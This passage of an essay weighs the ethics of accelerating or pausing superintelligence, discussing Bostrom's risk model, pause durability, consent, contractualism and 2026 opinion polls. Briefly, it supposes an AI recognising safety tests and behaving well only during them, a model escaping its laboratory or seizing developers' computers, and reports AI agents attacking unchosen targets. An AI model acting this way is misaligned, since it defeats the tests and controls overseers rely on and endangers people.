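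He then adds safety tests. At the start of the second phase the developers don't know whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or something in between. They run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30 per cent of the time. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. Using the test results is better than choosing a date in advance, but it assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well during it.

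The slogan also depends on someone being able to stop AI development. Carlsmith (2026) calls this ability "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, and lists it as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress on safety and good ways to judge the risk. (He works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.) A company that has raced for years to build AGI first may find it hardest to wait when it has just succeeded and its rivals are a few months behind. Bostrom acknowledges that the leader's advantage is small now. If it stays small, people who follow the first half of his advice may never get to follow the second.

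### What the model leaves out

Several readers objected that Bostrom had treated superintelligence as almost the only way to live much longer. He accepts that people should wait longer for superintelligence if death rates will fall without it. But his main results don't include a probability that this will happen, although he models eight scenarios for the progress of safety research.

The omission matters most in the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. If people alive today have a 10 per cent chance of getting the 1,400 years through ordinary medical research, their life expectancy without superintelligence is 176 years. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97 to 87 per cent, or to 49 per cent if the chance is 50 per cent. Bostrom replied that research on aging has been slow so far, and that civilisation might collapse before it succeeds. He agreed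 that progress on longevity would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that people who want to escape death sign up to have their brains preserved, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They argue that this offers better odds than an uncontrolled superintelligence and endangers nobody else. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve enough of the brain for later revival, but points out that hardly anyone uses them. Preservation also wouldn't let a dying patient see her children grow up.

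Other critics thought the paper's moral basis was too narrow. The paper counts how long and how well existing people live, but not what else they want. A grandmother may choose ten more years in a world that continues over a gamble on a thousand that could kill her and her grandchildren. One critic complained that the paper's assumptions settle the answer in advance. If only the lifespans of living people matter, and only AI can greatly extend them, it follows easily that we should accept enormous risks to build it.

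Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim this is the correct moral view. He sees it as part of a more complicated view and worth studying separately, just as his earlier papers studied what follows if future generations count. He added that governments, in practice, care much more about their present citizens than about people who may live thousands of years from now. The paper suggests that the effect of caring about grandchildren may roughly cancel out, because young people who could wait also have parents who can't.

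That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it limits how an accelerationist can use the results. Someone who quotes the 97 per cent figure to defend fast development has to believe that the only loss when humanity ends is the remaining years of the people who die, and few people believe that. According to the paper, its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The model also has only two outcomes, a long good life and sudden death. One reader pointed out that a small group might keep control of a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. If that would be worse than dying, the acceptable risk is lower than the formula implies.

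### What a month of pause buys

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how much safety a month of delay produces. He argues that this depends mainly on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In his model, a laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer.

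Gan distinguishes two kinds of danger, using terms from Bostrom's earlier work. State risk builds up every month that a dangerous model is in use. Step risk comes from each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. If a laboratory slows down, it takes the same steps over a longer time, so step risk stays the same and state risk grows. Slowing down therefore increases the total risk unless the laboratory uses the time to learn how to make its models safer.

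He then tests two promises a regulator might make. One is a ceiling on the danger each month, and the other is that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. In his main scenario, the last model in the 18-month period would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the danger would have to halve almost six times. If the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months. The 18-month period plus the 12-month delay gives the laboratory 30 months, so both promises can be kept only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as he assumes.

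A laboratory can keep both by working only on safety at first and then following its original development schedule late. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a laboratory that starts a year late can do the planned research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the others for safety. If it puts all the spare computing power into safety, the chance of losing control is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

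In this scenario, a delay of at most a year lowers the risk of a loss of control by 67 percentage points. That is about 90 times the reduction needed to offset the raw count of 62 million deaths, so the delay would be worthwhile even if a loss of control killed only one person in 90. But the scenario's numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and someone who starts from Barnett's 2 per cent would find a much smaller benefit.

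Like Binder and Bostrom, Gan judges another month of delay by weighing the safety gained against the harm from waiting. He is less confident than they are, though, that the month should come late. Later research may achieve more, and its results have less time to go out of date. But what researchers learn early protects people during every later stage, and a late pause can't undo an earlier disaster.

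In recommending "swift to harbor", Bostrom assumes that nearly all the danger from AI comes at the moment of launch. If a model could escape from a laboratory or take control of its developers' computers before anyone decided to launch it, racing through the first phase would be dangerous too. The incident that alarmed Amodei, in which AI agents attacked targets that nobody had chosen, is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

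### Whether a pause would ever end

All these calculations assume that a pause ends when it should. In November 2026, two LessWrong posts took opposite views of that assumption. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers the risk of stopping AI and not starting again for an extremely long time to be low. She compares people who worry about it to someone who is on fire but won't let anyone put out the flames, in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people won't forget about it.

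wolajacy, who expects a pause to frighten off investors and cause an AI winter, considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The post reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's title: "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The writer thinks that the present wave of investment may be the best chance humanity will ever get.

They could both be right, because they are worried about different lengths of time. A 40-year AI winter would be temporary, and humanity could recover from it completely, but most people who are now over 45 would be dead by the end. For someone who counts only the people alive today, even a temporary pause could lose most of what superintelligence could have given them.

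How much this danger matters depends on how much the pause lowers the risk from AI. We can use Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years and leave out deaths during the pause. A pause that lowers the risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent is then worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 16 per cent. If it lowers the risk only from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, that chance has to be below about 1 per cent. So Grace's position is easy to defend if AI is very dangerous, but people who think the danger is small have good reason to fear a permanent ban.

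Bostrom suggests that even if people don't forget about AI, they might pause too long by repeatedly putting off the launch, as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. This could also happen without any weakness of will. If the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young, each generation of them may reasonably prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one company, country or international body controlled the decision.

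Some supporters of a pause want it to last. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a group of plans for a worldwide pause that would ideally continue for decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on raising human intelligence, or governments would "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Such plans make wolajacy's fear reasonable. The fear has much less force against the alternative Alexander describes, in which careful companies pause only while they keep their joint lead over the others.

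Bostrom also finds that kind of pause relatively attractive, because it ends when a competitor catches up. He worries more about a government moratorium, particularly one that grows out of a popular movement against AI. He worries most that a strictly enforced international ban could become permanent, since nobody anywhere could carry on the work. But a pause that depends on a lead of a few months can't last long enough for research that needs years.

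Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes something in between. A leading company would stop trying to make its models more capable and move its staff to alignment and products. If other companies didn't follow, it would start training again, and if it gave up quickly it would lose a few months at most. If every company stopped, they would still have to agree on the conditions for restarting.

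## Consent to risks imposed on everyone

A mountaineer needs nobody's permission to risk her own life. If she switches to a route that is safer for her but sends rocks down onto a crowded path, the walkers below can object, even if the expected number of deaths stays the same. Comparing expected deaths, as in the break-even points for a delay, leaves out whether the people in danger agreed to the risk. AI developers would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. A slowdown also makes sick people wait longer for cures without their consent.

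In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion, or she can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas would cause 10, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him because doing so would be unfair to him.

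An accelerationist could compare the repairman to people who are already very ill, since a slowdown puts most of its risk on them. But the repairman is safe unless someone sends him in, while people who are very ill are in danger whatever happens to AI. Supporters of a slowdown can use another of Hansson's examples, from his entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks it reasonable to prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second option has half as many expected deaths, but people may give priority to avoiding large disasters, and extinction would be the largest.

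### Who agrees to the operation

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery explains why someone might rationally accept a large risk. He says the patient's decision depends on how much risk she can tolerate, how much she values later years and whether a more skilful surgeon may become available. Patients differ on these points, which is one reason surgeons have to ask for their consent. A surgeon who operated on a sleeping patient without asking would wrong her, even if the operation improved her chances. Operating without consent would be much harder to excuse if a mistake would also kill a healthy visitor beside her bed.

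One reader complained that the analogy left out the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis can help whoever decides. That is fair, but it means that while the 97 per cent figure may help people judge what they could sensibly agree to, it doesn't give a company the right to agree for them.

Doctors may operate without consent in an emergency if the patient is unconscious and will die before anyone can ask her. An accelerationist might say the same reasoning applies to AI, since nobody can ask all 8.3 billion people for consent. But most people can say what they want, and most would survive a delay of a few years. The emergency rule also doesn't allow a doctor to overrule a patient who has already refused.

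The surgery analogy also counts against a ban, because banning surgery overrides patients who want it. Emma Pierson, whose cancer risk is high, would rather wait than see AI move this fast, but she can't make that choice for a dying patient who would take the gamble. Heart patients can each decide for themselves, but a superintelligence that endangers anyone may endanger everyone, so some people will face a risk they would have refused whether or not AI is slowed.

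### A right not to be put at risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it stops violating someone's rights. If every chance counts, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. Nozick pointed out that people who believe in strong rights would need a reason to ignore chances below some limit, since they set no such limit for harms. They think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

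Officials still need limits on risk. Hansson reports that proposals usually treat a risk of death as too small to worry about if it is below one in 100,000 or one in a million, and that proposals to set the limit above one in 10,000 are hard to find. Barnett's 2 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe is 200 times one in 10,000. In the earlier worked example, no reduction in AI risk could make up for a one-year delay if the risk was below one in 1,800, but even that level is more than five times one in 10,000. So a person who only counts deaths could approve a risk that a safety regulator would normally investigate. The limits are a rough guide, though, because people often accept larger risks in return for large benefits.

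Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, looks for a solution by separating how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. Roughly, a harm is normal if it would need no special explanation. If someone's toaster killed their neighbour, people would ask what had gone wrong. People who fear AI think that losing control of a superintelligence would need no such explanation, because nobody knows how to control one. Accelerationists would regard it as a freak event. Smith's distinction describes this disagreement better than a single probability does, but doesn't settle it.

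A right against risk gives patients much less protection from a slowdown. If it covered every action that might delay a cure, a scientist would violate it by taking a long holiday, and a council would violate it by narrowing a road that ambulances use. Someone who believes in such a right will probably limit it to new dangers that other people create. This is close to Foot's view that the rescuers in the jeep may not drive over a man to reach the five.

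### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but lets other considerations override it. He thinks someone may expose you to a risk if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. For example, other people's driving endangers you, but in exchange you may drive too.

Driving is a good comparison for an accelerationist to use. Road injuries cause about 2 per cent of the world's deaths, so if current rates continue, the average person has roughly a one in fifty chance of dying that way, the same as Barnett's figure for AI. He could ask why, if people accept this risk for the sake of transport, they should not accept it for the sake of cures.

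Hansson's condition suggests several differences between the risks of road traffic and those of frontier AI. Nearly everyone uses roads or buys goods that travel on them, so most of the people in danger also benefit. Injured people and bereaved families can claim compensation, and voters can lower the speed limit if too many people die. With frontier AI, a few companies endanger billions of people who impose no comparable risk on them. Hansson describes a polluting factory whose neighbours bear all the health risks but receive only a small share of the profits, and a company building superintelligence puts everyone on Earth in the position of those neighbours.

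AI companies could partly answer this objection by sharing the benefits. If every country had a guaranteed supply of the cures and a share of the wealth, most people might be better off. A promise would hardly be enough, since hepatitis C can be cured and most people who have it still don't get proper treatment. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

A slowdown can be a fair exchange for people who expect to live through it. Drug regulation works that way, because patients take turns waiting while scientists test one another's medicines. In an AI slowdown, everyone would wait longer and face less danger. But a woman with six months to live would bear the burden of waiting and get almost none of the safety. Under Hansson's condition, a government that slows AI owes her something in return, such as easier access to experimental drugs or more money for research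 on her disease. She could receive that compensation while she is alive, whereas victims of extinction could not be compensated at all.

### Who gains from waiting

Bostrom thinks that old and sick people should generally want superintelligence sooner because they have less time to wait, and that poor or miserable people should too because they have less to lose if it goes wrong.

Suppose that launching a superintelligence today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and ten more years of safety research would reduce that to 5 per cent. If the launch succeeds, nobody dies of aging any more. A healthy 25-year-old has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the ten years, and an 85-year-old has a 20 per cent chance. Their chances of living to enjoy the benefits are:

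| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 25-year-old | 80% | 94% |
| 85-year-old | 80% | 19% |

In this example, anyone with less than about an 84 per cent chance of surviving the wait is better off if the launch happens now. Americans fall below that chance at around 65, or earlier if they are seriously ill. Only about a tenth of the world's people are over 65, so most people would gain from the delay, but a minority would lose a great deal.

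The conflict depends on how long the delay lasts and how much it reduces the risk. If a ten-year delay reduced the risk only from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the 25-year-old American man whose odds Barnett quoted would also do better with an immediate launch, because his chance of dying during those ten years is greater than one per cent. If a one-year delay reduced the risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, even the 85-year-old should wait, since she has about a nine in ten chance of surviving the year. The interests of old and young people therefore conflict most when a slowdown makes AI much safer but takes a long time.

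### What each person could accept in advance

Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) offers a way to justify a risk to people who never agreed to it. Contractualism, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it, holds that an action is right only if we can justify it to each person individually. On this view, many small complaints can't be added up to outweigh one large one. If we could either cure Ann of a fatal illness or spare a million people a mild headache, contractualism implies that we should cure Ann.

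Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains Frick's view with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines:

| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives, but with one leg paralysed |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children recover fully, and 1,000 children we can already name die |

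We expect about 1,000 deaths with either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. Frick judges each option by every child's prospects before anyone is vaccinated, and so prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to each child. If we choose Vaccine 2, we can tell all the parents, including those whose child later dies, that we chose what was best for their own child. We couldn't say that to the parents of the 1,000 named children if we chose Vaccine 3. Scanlon originally judged options by how people end up, and by that standard Vaccine 1 is best, because nobody who receives it loses as much as a child who dies. He later changed his mind, partly because of Frick's work.

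If launching a superintelligence gave every person better prospects than waiting, Frick's argument would permit it without anyone's actual consent. It would equally permit a slowdown that did the same. But in the example of the 25-year-old and the 85-year-old, no launch date is best for both. Waiting lowers the older woman's chances by 61 percentage points, and launching now lowers the younger one's by 14. If only the largest complaint counts, we should launch now, even if there are nine young people for every old one.

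That is a powerful argument for speed, but it also implies that one dying man's interests could justify a 50 per cent risk to everyone's life, which is hard to accept. A man who will die this month loses his only chance if we wait. With the same figures for the 25-year-old, the dying man's complaint is the largest as long as the risk of launching now is below about 53 per cent.

*Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (Ossenkopp 2026) describes a different version of the view that avoids this by adding up all complaints strong enough to be relevant. If a loss of 14 points is strong enough, the complaints of nine 25-year-olds total 126 points and outweigh the older woman's 61. So Frick's general approach can support either policy, depending on which complaints count.

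Rüger thinks it goes wrong for another reason. A villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of very thick glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with scars that lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of being behind thick glass. Each then has an expected value of 9.6 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.5 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's view permits us to let someone die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what we may do.

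His objection bears on a slowdown because some of the people a slowdown might harm are like Zeta and others are like hostages in opaque boxes. A man with motor neurone disease knows that he probably can't wait ten years. A healthy woman of 30 who will develop a brain tumour in eight years doesn't know it, so on Frick's view her complaint is tiny. If Rüger is right, her death matters as much as the man's when we decide whether to slow AI.

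AI also differs from the vaccines because it might kill everyone together. Suppose Vaccine 2 had one chance in a thousand of failing for all the children at once. Each child's prospects would be the same as before, but instead of about 1,000 deaths, there would almost certainly be none and a small chance of a million. Ossenkopp argues, as the title of his talk indicates, that views like Frick's can't handle cases where people's fates are linked.

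*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that judging risks in advance doesn't explain why we should compensate the people eventually harmed. If a risk was in your interest when we imposed it, it's unclear what we owe you if it then harms you. Most people would say we owe you something, and the same goes for patients who lose their lives or health during a justified slowdown.

### Priority for the worse off

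Many people think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the people who gain most from speed are mostly badly off. He points out that although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait.

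The argument also depends on how we decide who is worse off. If the worst off are those with the fewest years left, old people get priority. If the worst off are those who will have the shortest lives in total, Bostrom thinks that in rich countries this means people around 80, because younger people can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will. Both measures favour speed, at least in rich countries.

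However, both compare how long people would live without superintelligence. If we instead compare how people's lives might turn out, the worst off is a child whom AI kills at age three, who fares far worse than someone who dies of heart disease at 85 because a cure came late. A prioritarian who cares about outcomes has a strong reason to protect the child, and so to accept some delay. Speed also benefits the poor only if the cures reach them.

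A commenter on Bostrom's paper raised a harsher objection. In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the risk in his model could stand for the share of people who die at the launch, instead of the probability that everyone does. The formula that justifies a 97 per cent chance of extinction would then also justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that. The commenter argued that the gamble with extinction seems even worse, because if 3 per cent survived, they could have children and humanity could continue.

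The problem remains at lower risks. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its level each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 32 per cent. By the commenter's reasoning, launching then is no better than killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

Bostrom replied that the formula shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that going out and killing people may differ from letting technology advance, and that killing some people while others live for centuries creates an inequality that a shared risk does not. The point about inequality is good, since many people would rather share a danger than have some sacrificed for others. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is less convincing, because a company that launches a system so likely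 to kill everyone does more than let technology advance.

### What people say they want

Surveys show how far a company would be going against people's wishes, though they can't give consent on anyone's behalf. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four per cent thought that AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 per cent thought the pace was "about right" and 8 per cent thought it was "too slow".

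Other polls in 2026 found much the same. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also offered "not sure", which 16 per cent chose. YouGov (2026) asked twice in the spring:

| Poll of American adults, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | Not reported | 2% |
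| Labow (AP-NORC), 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The questions were about pace in general, and none mentioned cures or extinction. Someone who worries about her job can say that AI is moving too fast without wanting a pause. Fox News gave voters a more definite choice in December 2025, and eight in ten preferred careful development to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. Competition was the only reason given for speed, so a voter who wanted faster medical progress had no suitable answer.

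Age has no consistent effect on opinion. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than average to favour caution, and those over 65 were more likely to favour speed, as Bostrom's account of their interests would predict. But in YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 28 per cent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 per cent of older adults. Most people in every age group thought it was too fast. Bostrom warns that what people say they want may not match their interests, since they may disagree about the facts or care about their grandchildren. In 2023 YouGov found that 62 per cent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

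Many people may also doubt that AI will bring the cures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were divided about AI's effect on health care. Even people who believe in the cures might not want centuries of extra life. One reader of *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong post, suggested that people asked about living to 120 picture the illnesses of old age.

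The website *Should we build ASI* asks visitors to vote on whether to build a superintelligence with a 90 per cent chance of curing all diseases and letting people live as long as they like, and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. On Bostrom's assumptions, yes is clearly the better answer, because it gives people an average of 1,260 more years, compared with 40 for no. But visitors choose whether to take part, so we can't infer from their votes what most people think. The question also leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower, which most supporters of a slowdown want. A pollster could put all three options to a representative sample, and the results would be far more useful than those of another question about the pace of AI development.

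### Voting in place of consent

A majority can't consent for a minority the way a patient consents for herself. If 60 per cent of the patients on a ward vote for risky surgery, the surgeon still may not operate on the other 40 per cent. He can operate on only the patients who agree, but nobody can build a superintelligence that affects only the people who agree to it.

Requiring everyone's agreement wouldn't work either. Hansson points out that if each of us could veto every risk, we would all be able to block one another, resulting in "a society of stalemates". With AI, healthy people could veto a launch, while dying people could veto a delay. A vote at least gives each of them an equal say. Companies make most of these decisions now, and someone they never asked has more to complain about than someone who lost a fair vote.

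Majority rule has limits. Killing a few people for their organs would be wrong even if a majority voted for it, and if fast AI development wrongs the people it endangers in the same way, a vote can't justify it either. Losing voters usually accept a result because they can try again at the next election, but people who die waiting for a cure can't do that, and nobody could after an extinction. A slowdown with a fixed end date is easier to justify in this respect than a permanent ban, because voters can reconsider it.

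Children can't vote, although they have the most years to lose in a catastrophe and are usually best able to wait. If adults each voted for their own interests, they would therefore choose to launch a little too early. Many adults vote with their children in mind, which may correct for this.

Politicians don't always follow polls. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage. He can say that voters elected him to weigh such questions, and that a quick answer to a pollster can't replace a considered decision. But an election fought on many issues is weak evidence that voters accept a particular risk to their lives. AP-NORC also found that only 31 per cent of adults approved of how he was dealing with AI, and 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job.

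The case for treating a vote as consent is weakest for people in other countries, because an American majority can't consent on their behalf. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if Congress allows American companies to endanger everyone, about 96 per cent of the people at risk will have had no vote. Patients in India or Nigeria will also have had no vote if Congress bans AI that would have cured them.

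*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life gives governments a duty under international law to regulate AI. It also notes that UNESCO has encouraged governments to use AI to improve health and protect that right. Patients might therefore be able to appeal to the right to life against a slowdown that achieved nothing, as other people might against reckless development.

A treaty would give more countries a say, though governments that ignore their own citizens would sign it too. Countries that build AI could promise to share any cures, and countries that slow it could promise to pay for existing treatments in the places where people would wait longest for new ones. Either promise would give people who had no vote a better reason to accept the decision, though it would not amount to consent.
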